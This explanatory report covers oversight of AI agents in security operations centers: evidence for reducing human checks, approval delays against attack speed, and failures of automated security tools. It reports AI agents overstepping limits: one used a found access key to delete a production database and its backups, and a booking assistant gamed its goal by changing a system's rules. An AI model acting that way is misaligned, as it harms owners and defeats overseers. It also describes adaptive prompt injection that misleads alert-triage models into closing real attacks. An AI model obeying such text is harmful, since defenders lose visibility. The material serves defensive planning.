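Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix sets such standards in advance. In its row for isolating computers, an agent whose isolations are accurate for one quarter has grounds for promotion, which would let it isolate up to five workstations per incident on its own. Two false isolations in a quarter are grounds for demotion.

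A quarter without errors is stronger evidence of reliability when the agent has isolated more computers. A SOC that isolates two computers a week has 26 isolations in a quarter. If none are wrong, that supports only the claim that the agent's error rate is below about 11%. At that volume, an agent that is wrong 5% of the time would still have a quarter without errors about one time in four. At 25 isolations a week, a quarter without errors would support the claim that the error rate is below 1%.

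The weaker evidence may still be enough. In the earlier cost example, a SOC could accept an error rate of 10.7% without review when each uncaught error cost $200. A wrongly isolated workstation might cost about that much if the help desk releases it within minutes. The promotion excludes servers. If wrongly isolating a server cost $20,000, the limit would be about 0.1%, and at two isolations a week the SOC would need almost 30 years without an error to show that its error rate was that low.

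The demotion rule has the opposite weakness, because it counts errors regardless of how many isolations the agent makes. In the SOC with 25 isolations a week, an agent that was right 99% of the time would have two or more false isolations in about 84% of quarters. In the quieter SOC, an agent that was wrong 5% of the time would reach two in only 38% of quarters. A better policy would require 300 checked isolations with no errors for promotion and set an error rate for demotion, with immediate demotion for any single error that does serious harm.

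Analysts review every isolation while the agent needs their approval. Once it is promoted to act without approval, a quarter with no reported errors might only mean that nobody checked, so renewing its authority to act alone should require a minimum number of sampled checks.

Each row of the matrix also has an expiry date, after which a person must approve every action until the accountable manager renews the row based on the agent's recent record. The sample row for firewall cleanup expires after six months. The other triggers depend on someone noticing an event, but expiry takes effect even if no one is paying attention. It is much less useful if managers renew rows without reading the record, so the matrix tracks how often this happens.

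### What should restart full checking

A system's record applies only to the version that produced it. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) covers audits of the items a search system leaves out, and its guarantees hold only if the team finalizes the system before seeing the audit results. If a team finds errors in a sample and rewrites the agent's instructions to prevent them, that sample is no longer a valid test of the revised agent.

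The team should therefore restart full checking everywhere the agent works when its main prompt is rewritten, just as it should for a new model. If a new tool or data source affects only some alert types, the team can restart full checking for those alone. It can first run the changed agent on old cases with known answers to find out quickly whether the agent has lost an ability. Live checks are still necessary because results on old cases don't show how the agent handles new ones.

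The agent's surroundings can also change while the agent stays the same. This is why the agent tested by Chen and colleagues left so many harmless password-theft alerts open in the later period. The same detection rule produced most of the alerts in both periods, but 87.7% of the later harmless alerts came from programs that hadn't appeared in the earlier set. The agent correctly dismissed 87.5% of the alerts about familiar programs, but only 47.4% of those about unfamiliar ones. A SOC could therefore return to full checking for any alert that involves a program, login method or attack technique missing from the agent's record.

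Slow changes have no obvious starting date, so a team needs a way to detect drift, a gradual decline in performance. A control chart plots the error rate in each week's sample against a limit based on a period when the agent was working well. With a normal error rate p₀ and n checks a week, the usual limit is

p₀ + 3 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n)

If p₀ is 2% and n is 200, the limit is just under 5%, so 10 or more errors in a week raise an alarm. An agent whose error rate stayed at 2% would cause a false alarm about once in 130 weeks. If its error rate rose to 5%, the chance of an alarm would be 55% each week.

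Chen and colleagues suggest an alarm at two standard deviations instead of three, which eight errors would set off in this example. The chance of noticing the rise in any one week would increase to 79%, but there would be a false alarm about once every 20 weeks. That's a good tradeoff if an alarm only leads someone to investigate, and a worse one if it sends every output back to analysts. Their design has a second trigger that makes the system relearn its instructions from recent cases if a sample of closed alerts contains any missed threat. They don't report testing either trigger in live use.

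Dropzone AI tracks its agent's results as rolling averages over several time frames and watches for shifts after each update. Longer averages smooth out random noise but take longer to show a real change, so shorter ones are more useful for deciding whether to resume checking every output.

Charts of error rates are a poor way to track missed attacks, since most weeks would show zero errors whether the agent was good or bad. A team can watch for warning signs that don't require checking answers, such as a sudden rise in the share of alerts the agent closes or in searches that return nothing. These changes don't prove that the agent is failing, but monitoring every output for them takes almost no effort.

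Evidence can be phased out gradually as it ages. ISO's *Sampling-based conformity assessment*, a draft technical report that explicitly covers AI classification systems, includes a method that gives older results less weight. For example, a team might count 300 clean checks from last quarter as 150, and 300 from the quarter before as 75. This method suits slow change better than a switch to a new model, because the old model's record may be very weak evidence of how the new one will perform.

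### The skills and labels that full checking provides

Checking every output also trains analysts. At the university where Banstola and colleagues worked, most analysts were students who spent one or two years in the SOC, working 10 to 20 hours a week, and learned the job largely by triaging alerts. If an agent closes the routine alerts, new analysts see fewer examples of the normal activity they need to know to recognize something abnormal. No study seems to have measured how fast SOC analysts lose skill in this way, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

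The loss would matter most when the agent failed. Under Dodge's plan, inspectors must be able to return to full checking at once, but a SOC that has cut its staff or let them get out of practice can't do that. To stay prepared, a SOC could give each analyst a regular share of alerts to investigate from the raw logs without the agent, and occasionally switch the agent off for a shift to test whether the team can cope. These exercises take up some of the time the agent saves.

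Fewer checks also produce fewer labels, the human decisions that show which outputs were right. For an alert type with 30 alerts a week, reviewers who check every output label 300 cases in 10 weeks, but they would need almost two years to label as many from a 10% sample. Any later change to the agent therefore takes far longer to test.

Some systems, such as AACT and Chen's agent, need recent labels to keep working. If such a system's own closures entered the data as though analysts had made them, it would learn that its past decisions were correct, including the wrong ones. A SOC should record whether an analyst or the system made each decision, and train only on the analysts' decisions. It should also set a minimum number of human-checked cases for each alert type, even for types where the system hasn't made a known mistake in months.

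## How attackers affect the case for human approval

The statistics used to decide when checks can be reduced treat an agent's mistakes as accidents, but attackers adapt to a security operations center's defenses. An attacker can do damage while an approval request waits, which is a reason to let the agent act alone. But attackers can also write text that misleads the agent, so there is still a reason to require approval.

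### How fast attackers move

Most figures on attack speed come from companies that sell protection. CrowdStrike (2026) sells security software and monitoring, and ReliaQuest (2026) sells AI agents for security operations. Both measure breakout time, which is how long an attacker takes to move to another system after first gaining access. The *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (Palo Alto Networks, 2026), also from a security vendor, measures the time to data theft. Sophos (2026) draws on 661 cases that its responders and monitoring teams handled. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business.

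| Source | Measure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Average breakout by criminal groups | 29 minutes (fastest: 27 seconds) |
| ReliaQuest | Average breakout | 34 minutes (fastest: 4 minutes) |
| Palo Alto Networks | First access to data theft, in the fastest cases | 72 minutes |
| Sophos | First access to reaching the server that manages accounts | 3.4 hours |
| Sophos | Median time inside the network before discovery | 3 days |
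| Kutscher | Median time inside the network before discovery | 14 days |

The two breakout averages are close, so half an hour is a reasonable planning figure for a criminal who intends to spread. Many intrusions are slower, and the 72 minutes applies only to the fastest quarter of cases, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). For espionage, Mandiant's median time to discovery was 122 days. When an intruder has already been inside for weeks, a 45-minute approval usually makes little difference, and better detection would help far more than a faster response.

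Other attackers don't need to spread. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group that takes over employees' accounts through deceptive phone calls and copies data from online services. The group went from account takeover to data theft in under five minutes. The intruder in the accountant's mailbox could be just as fast.

### How fast defenders respond

The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) asked organizations how long they usually take to get from detecting a confirmed threat to scoping or containing it. By their own estimates, 3% take seconds, 40% minutes, 38% hours, and 13% a day or more. So about half of them are too slow to stop an average breakout, even if they detect the intruder at once. The *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) found that 68% of organizations detect attacks on user accounts within 24 hours, but only 55% contain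 them in that time.

Approval probably accounts for only part of this delay. In Kohgadai's survey, investigating one alert took about 75 minutes on average. An agent that gathered the evidence in a few minutes and then asked for approval would remove much of the delay and keep the gate. ReliaQuest compares containment in four minutes using AI and automation with 16 hours by hand, but gives no figure for this middle arrangement. (Its announcement also describes the 16 hours both as a maximum and as an average.)

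Approval takes longest when nobody is at work. Sophos found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, outside business hours, and that 79% of data theft also happened then. With a 40-hour working week, 76% of all hours fall outside business hours, so the timing of data theft may be little more than chance. Even so, an approval step that relies on daytime staff will be unattended during most attacks.

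### When an approval comes too late

Suppose an intruder takes control of the accountant's laptop during the night and needs 30 minutes to spread:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:12 | The intruder takes control of the laptop. |
| 3:16 | The agent finishes its investigation and asks to isolate the laptop. |
| 3:42 | The intruder reaches a file server. |
| 4:01 | The on-call analyst approves the request, 45 minutes after the agent sent it. |

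The analyst made the right decision, but 19 minutes too late. Isolating the laptop doesn't remove the intruder from the server, and a perfect reviewer who took just as long would have done no better.

Breakout times vary, so a faster approval helps even if some attackers still spread first. If we roughly model these times as exponentially distributed with an average of 29 minutes, the chance that an intruder hasn't spread after t minutes is e^(−t/29). Containment at 4:01, 49 minutes after the break-in, would be in time in about 18% of cases. A 10-minute approval would raise that to 62%, and letting the agent act alone at 3:16 would raise it to 87%. In this model, shortening the approval to 10 minutes gives most of the benefit of removing it.

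### Authorizing containment in advance

The usual answer to fast attacks is to approve a narrow kind of containment in advance. The SOC writes down which detection triggers the action, which machines or accounts it may affect, how many at once, and whom the agent must notify. For example, the agent might isolate a single workstation when the EDR tool detects a password-stealing program, then wake the on-call analyst. A person still decides each case, but only after the agent has acted, when the analyst chooses whether to release the machine or keep it isolated.

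In *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (Gibson, 2026), Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at Dariel, recommends letting AI act autonomously to isolate one laptop or block a known malicious domain. He wants business leaders to decide which processes nobody may interrupt, and which can tolerate "maybe one or two percent" wrongful actions that staff reverse by hand. The Australian Signals Directorate also accepts autonomous actions if they are narrow, preapproved and reversible.

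*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared automatic containment with human review in a simulated company of 200 people. When the system acted on an AI model's verdicts, it contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes. When a person reviewed every alert, the company contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes. Automation reduced the number of reviews from 76 a day to 6, but two of its 16 daily actions (12.5%) hit harmless activity, far above Slankamenac's one or two percent.

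Automation's extra speed roughly made up for the attacks it missed, but only if stopping the spread was all that mattered. Under the exponential model, and assuming every case took the median time, human review and automation would each have contained about 12 attacks before they spread. Human review would also have contained about 20 more after they had spread, compared with four or five for automation.

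The human delay was part of the simulation, so a SOC with faster or slower analysts would get a different result. The simulated company faced dozens of attacks a day. A real company of that size might face a serious one every few months, and if harmless look-alikes were still as common, nearly all automatic containments would be wrongful. Canale concludes that automatic action suits a small set of cases with high confidence and a small blast radius. A SOC can automate those cases while people review the remaining alerts.

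### Text that attackers write for the agent

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is analyzing as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in the material. SOC agents are especially exposed because attackers write much of what these agents read, including phishing emails, the names of planted files, and some of the text in logs.

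Criminals already use prompt injection. CrowdStrike reports that in 2025 attackers injected malicious prompts into legitimate generative AI tools at more than 90 organizations to generate commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike doesn't describe these tools as SOC agents, so the figure doesn't show how often attackers mislead defensive systems.

Canale tested two Google models that decided whether to close alerts. Fixed text that resembled instructions rarely made them close attack alerts. It caused the smaller model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, to close one and the stronger model, Gemini 4, to close none.

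An attacker that adapted did much better. In this test, another AI model wrote text for the fields an attacker controls, checked whether the alert was closed, and tried again. The results below exclude attacks that the models dismissed even without manipulation (19 of 46 for flash-lite and 4 of 28 for Gemini 4).

| Model | Closed after one attempt | Closed after all attempts | With limits on closing alerts |
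|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite (up to eight attempts) | 22% | 56% | 30% |
| Gemini 4 (up to four attempts) | 17% | 17% | 8% |

The successful text gave plausible but false explanations for the activity. The prompt told the models to treat every field as untrusted data, but that can't stop a lie, because a model can treat the lie as data and still be misled by it. Pandey and Bhujang, whom Canale cites, likewise found that false context worked where direct commands failed. Ordinary software let the model close an alert only if the model stated a confidence of at least 0.9 and a separately calculated risk score was below 0.9.

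These rates are uncertain. Gemini 4's 17% is only four of 24 cases. A real attacker usually wouldn't see the verdict, and each failed attempt risks alerting an analyst. But he could infer the verdict from whether he was locked out, or practice on his own copy of a commercial product.

The results show why a good record may not hold against an attacker. A random sample estimates how often the agent is wrong about ordinary alerts. Even if it wrongly closes only 1% of them, an attacker who finds one kind of activity that it always dismisses can use that activity to get past it every time.

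An attacker may not need to mislead the agent if he can use an unfamiliar technique. Canale's recommended system detected 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types used to tune its rules, but only 14 of 81 (17%) of types added later. The weakness came from the system's detection rules, not its language model, but a SOC that relied on the 88% figure would still have greatly overestimated how many new attacks the system would detect.

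The same system offers some evidence for a defense. Its software sends high-risk alerts and some rare, severe signals straight to analysts, so the language model can't close them. In three simulated runs, this protected 102 of the 127 detected attacks. Gemini 4 decided the other 25 and hid none of them from analysts. The adaptive attacker targeted seven and failed to hide any. Twice the model closed the alert under attack, but each time another alert remained that the attacker couldn't influence.

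All seven attempts failed, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 35%. In three further runs without manipulation, Gemini 4 hid four of 23 attacks from analysts. Limiting what the model can close is useful, but the seven failed attempts don't show that the system is safe.

### Provoking the defender into causing harm

An attacker can also try to make a legitimate user or server look hostile, so that the company's own security agent causes disruption by disabling the account or isolating the machine. If the agent locks out an analyst or administrator, it may also slow the response to a real attack elsewhere.

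According to Gibson, Slankamenac warns that attackers may push an agent "towards a particular action". How often this would work is unknown. Canale's attacker tried only to get alerts closed, and the two wrongful containments a day were responses to ordinary harmless activity.

Human approval is only a partial defense, because an attacker's false evidence can fool the reviewer as well as the AI. The reviewer has one advantage if she can phone the employee involved and ask what they are doing. A list of protected servers and a cap on how many machines the AI can isolate reduce the harm even when the deception works, and the SOC can add the defenders' own accounts to the list. Releasing machines quickly also helps, because an attacker gains little from getting a laptop isolated if the help desk restores it in five minutes.

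### Narrowing authority where the agent reads untrusted text

Wherever an agent reads content that an outsider could have written, the SOC should require approval for actions that could do serious damage or tighten the limits on them. For example, an agent that reads incoming email should need approval to disable accounts. If it must disable them too quickly to wait for approval, the SOC can restrict it to ordinary users' accounts and to one account per incident.

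Almost everything in a SOC contains some text from outsiders, so applying this rule to every action would bring back the delays that help fast attackers. A more practical version depends on which evidence justifies the action. The EDR tool's own record that a program read stored passwords is harder to fake than the program's name or description. Ordinary software can require evidence like that record before it allows automatic containment.

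The agent should also verify innocent explanations for suspicious activity. If text in a log refers to approved maintenance, the agent should look for the approval in the change records, which ideally the attacker can't edit. If it finds no match, it should disregard the explanation. This check improves safety and takes only seconds, so it doesn't delay containment much.

An agent's read access also needs limits. An injected instruction could lead the agent to search mailboxes unrelated to the alert, and nobody approves individual searches. An agent investigating one reported email rarely needs access to every mailbox in the company.

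### The dispute over machine-speed defense

Some security professionals want defensive AI to act without waiting for people. Aubley (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI Defense* that it's time to take AI "off the leash" so that defenders can find and fix threats at machine speed. ReliaQuest describes manual response as a race that defenders can't win. Google Cloud (2026) calls human-speed triage obsolete because the median time between one criminal group gaining access and handing it to another is 22 seconds.

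The 22-second figure measures how quickly the first group hands over to the second, not how soon the second group does damage. Kutscher explains that the handover is almost immediate because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in. The figure is a good reason to treat a minor malware alert as urgent, as Kutscher recommends, but it doesn't prove that a ten-minute approval is useless.

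Breakout times are better evidence for acting quickly, but they only support containing attacks faster. Closing an alert ten minutes sooner doesn't stop an attacker, and an agent manipulated by the attacker might close the alert that would have exposed the attack. The case for speed therefore doesn't justify letting an agent dismiss alerts or delete evidence without human approval.

People who favor widening autonomy slowly can cite the risk that attackers will manipulate AI systems, and the weakness of current controls. Greene found that 73% of organizations use AI agents or automations that need credentials, but no single control, such as approvals or audit trails, is in use at more than 40%. Lemon reports that the share of organizations with fully automated response fell from 16% in 2024 to 13% in 2025, probably because of worries about false positives and disruption. A drop this small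 could be due to chance.

Sophos also found no major change in attackers' behavior because of AI, and Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and system failures. The cases behind both findings end in 2025, and both attackers' and defenders' AI has improved since. In any case, a 29-minute breakout is just as hard to stop when the attacker doesn't use AI.

Human approval also delays containment, and it would prevent few mistakes if reviewers performed like Anthropic's testers, who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

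Which side is right about a particular action depends on whether waiting or a wrongful containment would cost more. Let P be the chance that the attack is real, D the extra loss from waiting if it is, and W the cost of containing something harmless. If a reviewer would decide correctly, the break-even point has the same form as the threshold for closing alerts, and acting at once is better when

P > W / (W + D)

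In the timeline, waiting 45 minutes for approval raised the chance of spread by about 69 percentage points. If spread costs $50,000, D is $34,500. The $50,000 and the other costs below are invented.

| Containment | D | W | Act at once if P is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation, fast attacker | $34,500 | $200 | 0.6% |
| Ordinary server, fast attacker | $34,500 | $20,000 | 37% |
| Payment server, fast attacker | $34,500 | $500,000 | 94% |
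| Workstation, intruder present for weeks | $100 | $200 | 67% |

When a fast attacker may be on a workstation, the case for isolating it immediately is strong even if the agent is usually wrong. The 0.6% threshold is too permissive as a working rule, since it would allow more than 150 wrongful isolations for each real attack. Employees would soon object, and an attacker could easily provoke more wrongful isolations. But a SOC could require far better accuracy and still let the agent act without approval.

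For the payment server, the agent would have to be right 94% of the time, including against people trying to deceive it. Few SOCs could show that their agent meets this standard, so they should keep the approval and have someone available at night to give it. The same applies to a server that an intruder could use to take over the whole company. However, D would be much larger there too, and a slow approval could be as dangerous as a wrong action.

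A limited trial would show a SOC how often the agent isolates the wrong machine. Real intrusions are too rare to show how much the extra speed helps, so the SOC would need staged attacks to measure that, including some in which the testers try to mislead the agent.

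## What went wrong when automated security tools failed

Security tools can also do serious damage with no attacker involved. The five failures reconstructed here happened at CrowdStrike, Microsoft, SentinelOne and Cloudflare between 2023 and 2025. All five were failures of conventional automation in which no AI agent chose an action. They are still useful for planning oversight of agents because the companies published detailed accounts of what broke and how long repairs took.

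### The untested field in CrowdStrike's update

CrowdStrike's EDR program, the Falcon sensor, runs on customers' computers. In 2024 the company released new versions of the sensor in stages, first on its own computers, then to early adopters, then to everyone. It sent out detection rules separately, as data files that the sensor reads, to protect customers quickly against new attack techniques, and it did not release those files in stages.

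The fault dates from February 2024, when a new sensor version added a type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the rule type defined 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. For months this did no harm because every rule accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never read it. On July 19, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a specific value for that input. The sensor tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

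The rule had passed an automated validator, but the validator made the same mistake as the rule by assuming there would be 21 inputs. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) also attributes the company's confidence to a stress test in March and the success of earlier rules of the same type.

The four earlier rules had worked, but four successes are weak evidence because they are consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%. They were also no evidence about this fault, because none of the four rules used the 21st field. Similarly, an agent's record of correctly isolating 300 workstations is little evidence of what will happen the first time it isolates a server.

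The file was live for 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total but including many that ran critical services. CrowdStrike withdrew the file, which protected computers that hadn't received it yet but did not repair the ones that had crashed. Microsoft published instructions for fixing those by hand. About 99% of sensors were back online by July 29.

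CrowdStrike then made the sensor check the length of its list before reading from it, and changed its tests to try a specific value in every field. It now tests each new rule before release, instead of only the first of its type. It also began releasing rules in stages, pausing after each stage to check for crashes or a jump in false positives. Customers now have more control over when and where they receive the rules.

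### The shortcuts that Microsoft Defender deleted

Microsoft Defender, a security program for Windows, has a rule that stops macros in Office documents from calling certain Windows functions, a common trick in malicious files. On January 13, 2023, an update to Defender's detection data made this rule match ordinary shortcut files behind Start menu and taskbar icons, and Defender deleted the files.

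*Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023) reports that only computers with the rule in block mode lost files. In audit mode, the rule records what it would have blocked without blocking it. A customer who had run the new data in audit mode for a few hours would have seen the false matches without losing any files.

AppRiver (2023), a Microsoft reseller, reposted Microsoft's incident notices, which omit which tests the update had passed and how many computers it affected. The deletions began at 8:51 a.m. UTC. Microsoft first disabled the rule, then released corrected data at 6:03 p.m., more than nine hours after the deletions began. Four versions of the data contained the fault, but as late as January 16 the notices listed only one, so an administrator relying on them could have wrongly concluded that computers with one of the other three were safe.

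The correction prevented more deletions but didn't restore what had already been deleted. Microsoft published a script that recreated shortcuts for many of the affected programs, and later versions also recovered files from copies that Windows had saved. The company closed the incident on January 19 and promised better testing and release procedures and faster detection of similar problems.

Losing one shortcut is trivial, because the program it points to is still there. The harm came from repeating the same mistake on a great many computers. A SOC estimating the blast radius of an agent's action should therefore ask how many times the agent could repeat it before anyone noticed.

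### SentinelOne's empty backup

SentinelOne, another EDR company, had an outage on May 29, 2025, caused by an old system for managing its cloud network that it was replacing. According to SentinelOne (2025), creating a new account triggered the old system, which compared the live network settings with its stored copy. Because of a software flaw, it treated the differences as errors and restored the copy. The copy was empty because the old system no longer tracked these settings, so restoring it deleted the routes that connected SentinelOne's services in every region.

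The comparison was the only check SentinelOne describes, and it failed. A much simpler check that refused any change that would delete every route would probably have prevented the outage.

Monitoring raised an alarm after 13 minutes, and engineers found the missing routes 37 minutes later. They had to restore some by hand, which took until 8:05 p.m. UTC, about six and a half hours after the deletion. Clearing the backlog of data took until the next morning.

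Customers' computers stayed protected because the program on each one can detect and block attacks without connecting to SentinelOne. But security teams couldn't log in to the console where they view alerts and manage their defenses, and their own software couldn't connect to the service.

A SOC agent that relied on the console would have lost access too, and might have taken its failed searches as a sign of safety, as the agents in Tsegai's tests did with searches that found nothing. An agent's tools should therefore distinguish a search that found no records from one that didn't run, and the agent should send the case to a person if the search didn't run.

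SentinelOne reviewed its automatic triggers so that the old system couldn't start again during the changeover. It also backed up the current routes, began testing automated recovery, and sped up plans for a status page that doesn't depend on its main systems.

### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its products uses a machine learning model to predict whether a request comes from a person or a bot. The model depends on a file that lists which request features to use, and Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes.

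On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare caused duplicate entries in the file that lists the features used by its bot-detection model. The software that reads the file had a limit of 200 features, more than three times the number normally in use. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit and the software crashed, so visitors to many websites got error pages. The model had not misjudged anything, according to the chief executive's account (Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*).

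Cloudflare was making the permission change gradually, one part of the database at a time, but this gave no protection and made the fault harder to diagnose. The file went to the whole network at once, whichever part of the database had produced it. Good and bad files alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because of this pattern and partly because Cloudflare's separately hosted status page happened to go down at the same time.

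A SOC could make the same mistake with an agent. Suppose it tests new instructions for the agent on 5% of alerts, and the agent can add exceptions to detection rules. If those exceptions apply to the whole company, the trial can affect alerts outside that 5%.

The first errors appeared at 11:28 a.m. UTC, and it took the team until 1:37 p.m. to be confident that the file was the cause. They stopped the production of new files, put an old one in its place, and had most traffic flowing by 2:30 p.m. Everything was back to normal at 5:06 p.m. (Cloudflare later gave the length of the outage as about two hours and ten minutes, but Prince's timeline shows about three hours before the main fix.)

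An older version of the same software failed less visibly. It kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. An AI agent's mistakes are more likely to look like this than like a crash.

### The kill switch that set off an outage

On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare began increasing how much of each web request its filter could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. It made the change through its gradual release system. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers turned the tool off with a kill switch that immediately disables misbehaving rules.

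Cloudflare (2025) confirms that the kill switch set off the outage. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but code that ran later tried to use the rule's result and failed because there was none. The engineers followed the written procedure, and Cloudflare had used the switch several times before, but never on this kind of rule, which runs a second set of rules. The bug in the code that failed had gone unnoticed for years.

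Affected websites, which accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles, returned errors for 25 minutes. An automatic alarm went off within three minutes, and engineers ended the outage by reversing the change.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats the outage as harm from a system designed to improve reliability. Seventeen days earlier, Prince had listed more kill switches among the planned improvements. That was still a sensible plan, because without a kill switch there is no fast way to turn off a faulty feature. But a kill switch changes a running system like any other command, and it needs to be tested on everything it might have to stop.

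The switch also relied on a configuration system that sends changes to every Cloudflare server within seconds, with no gradual release. An emergency may justify that, but there was no emergency here. Cloudflare says the testing tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so the engineers could have turned it off on a few servers first.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its plan to prevent similar outages, adds that the company's own security controls had kept staff from the tools they needed during both incidents. *Code Orange* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026, Cloudflare was releasing most internal configuration changes gradually and reversing them automatically if something broke. Software that received an unreadable file would keep using the last good one. Staff also had backup ways into 18 key services, and more than 200 of them had practiced using these in a drill.

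Even this safety program caused an outage, on February 20, 2026. Cloudflare (2026) traces it to an attempt to automate a task that staff had been doing by hand.

### Stopping the fault and repairing the damage

In most of these cases, it took much longer to repair the damage than to stop the fault:

| Failure | Time to stop or correct the fault | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes | Nearly 11 days, for about 99% of sensors |
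| Microsoft Defender | 9 hours | 6 days until Microsoft closed the incident, with some shortcuts still missing |
| SentinelOne | 6.5 hours | 20 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 18 | 3 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Cloudflare, December 5 | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |

Recovery took days when the damage was on customers' own computers, and hours or less when the company could fix its central systems. A SOC agent can cause both kinds of damage. If it wrongly isolates 500 laptops, the team can release them all from one console, as long as the console works. If it deletes a file from each laptop, the team may have to repair them one at a time.

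### Releasing changes in stages

The main lesson these failures share is to release changes in stages. The operator gives a change to a small group of machines or customers, watches for problems, and gives it to more only if none appear. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, 85,000 would have been affected instead of 8.5 million.

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare already released software in stages, but they exempted data files and settings, partly because these had to change quickly to keep up with attackers. A change to an AI agent's instructions, tools or permissions can alter how the agent behaves everywhere it works, even if the change looks minor because a team can make it without installing software. These changes should therefore go out in stages, as should new models.

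Releasing changes gradually delays protection. If intruders are already using a new technique, and typically spread within half an hour, an hour's delay in releasing a detection rule could matter. But Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are "rarely necessary", and an urgent need to reword an agent's instructions on every computer at once seems unlikely.

The right size for the first group depends on how often the fault appears. CrowdStrike's file crashed computers so reliably that a few dozen test machines would have been enough. Suppose instead that a new version of an agent wrongly isolates one in 1,000 of the computers it monitors each day. A first group of 500 computers would have a 39% chance of at least one wrong isolation on the first day, and the trial would have to run for six days to raise that chance to 95%. Without a trial, a company with 50,000 computers would have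 about 50 wrong isolations a day.

Staged release is much less effective against missed attacks, because the first group may not be attacked. In its usual form, it also wouldn't have helped SentinelOne, since nothing was being released. The closest equivalent would have been a rule limiting the old system to changing one region at a time.

### What is different about an AI agent

Conventional software usually fails the same way under the same conditions. CrowdStrike could reproduce its crash, find the exact line of code and add a check, so it could reasonably say the scenario was "now incapable of recurring". An AI agent may handle the same alert correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth. Better instructions can make the mistake rarer but can't rule it out. The nearest equivalent to CrowdStrike's fix is a limit outside the model, such as denying the agent a permission.

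The older failures were also easy to notice. Computers crashed, icons disappeared and websites returned errors, so operators usually knew within minutes that something was wrong. If an agent starts closing alerts about real attacks as harmless, the failure will be harder to notice because the console will show fewer open alerts than usual.

Conventional tools also have a fixed set of actions. Defender's faulty rule could delete the files it matched, but it couldn't look for a password and log in to another system. An agent with general-purpose tools might do that if it seemed to be a way to finish its task.

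Agents also have some advantages. A capable agent told to replace a full table of network routes with an empty one might well stop and ask whether that was right, which SentinelOne's old system couldn't do. Cloudflare now uses AI to review its code for violations of its engineering rules, and anything the AI flags gets an extra human review. This use is fairly safe because the AI can waste a reviewer's time or miss a bug, but it can't break anything by itself.

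### Agents that deleted or changed the wrong thing

AI agents destroyed live data in 2026, though the known cases come from programming and general IT work rather than from SOCs. In April, an agent deleted the startup PocketOS's production database, which held the live data the business ran on. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent worked in the programming tool Cursor and ran on Claude Opus, an Anthropic model. During a routine task, it found an access key in the company's code and used it to delete both the database and the backups.

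These are secondhand accounts, so details such as the type of key are less certain than the facts in the vendors' reports. But it is clear enough that the main weakness was a key that allowed deletion without requiring a person's approval. The backups didn't help because the agent could delete them too, and backups protect against an agent only if it can't reach them.

In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"), Antipov (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database in July after mistaking it for a test copy. The backups restored only part of the data. Requiring approval might not have prevented this, because a reasonable person would have agreed to a request to reset the test database. To reveal the mistake, the request would have needed to show the database's real name and address, taken from the system itself, not from the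 agent's description.

Some deletions are too fast for a supervisor to interrupt. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted a developer's files at that rate. Thousands of files would be gone by the time a supervisor had read the first line of the log. A limit on how many files the agent may delete before it has to stop would work better than supervision. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes another reported case, in which an agent with access to a production server erased the show's finished edit.

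An agent can also follow its instructions too literally. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a customer's AI assistant for booking gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The agency connects this to specification gaming, in which an AI achieves the stated goal in a way its user didn't want. A SOC that judged its agent by how few alerts were left open would risk the same problem, since the easiest way to reduce that number is to close them.

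It is hard to say how common such failures are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents did harm with no attacker involved, but Cyera sells products for controlling agents, so it has a reason to look for such cases. More importantly, calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many agents were running and how much work they did.

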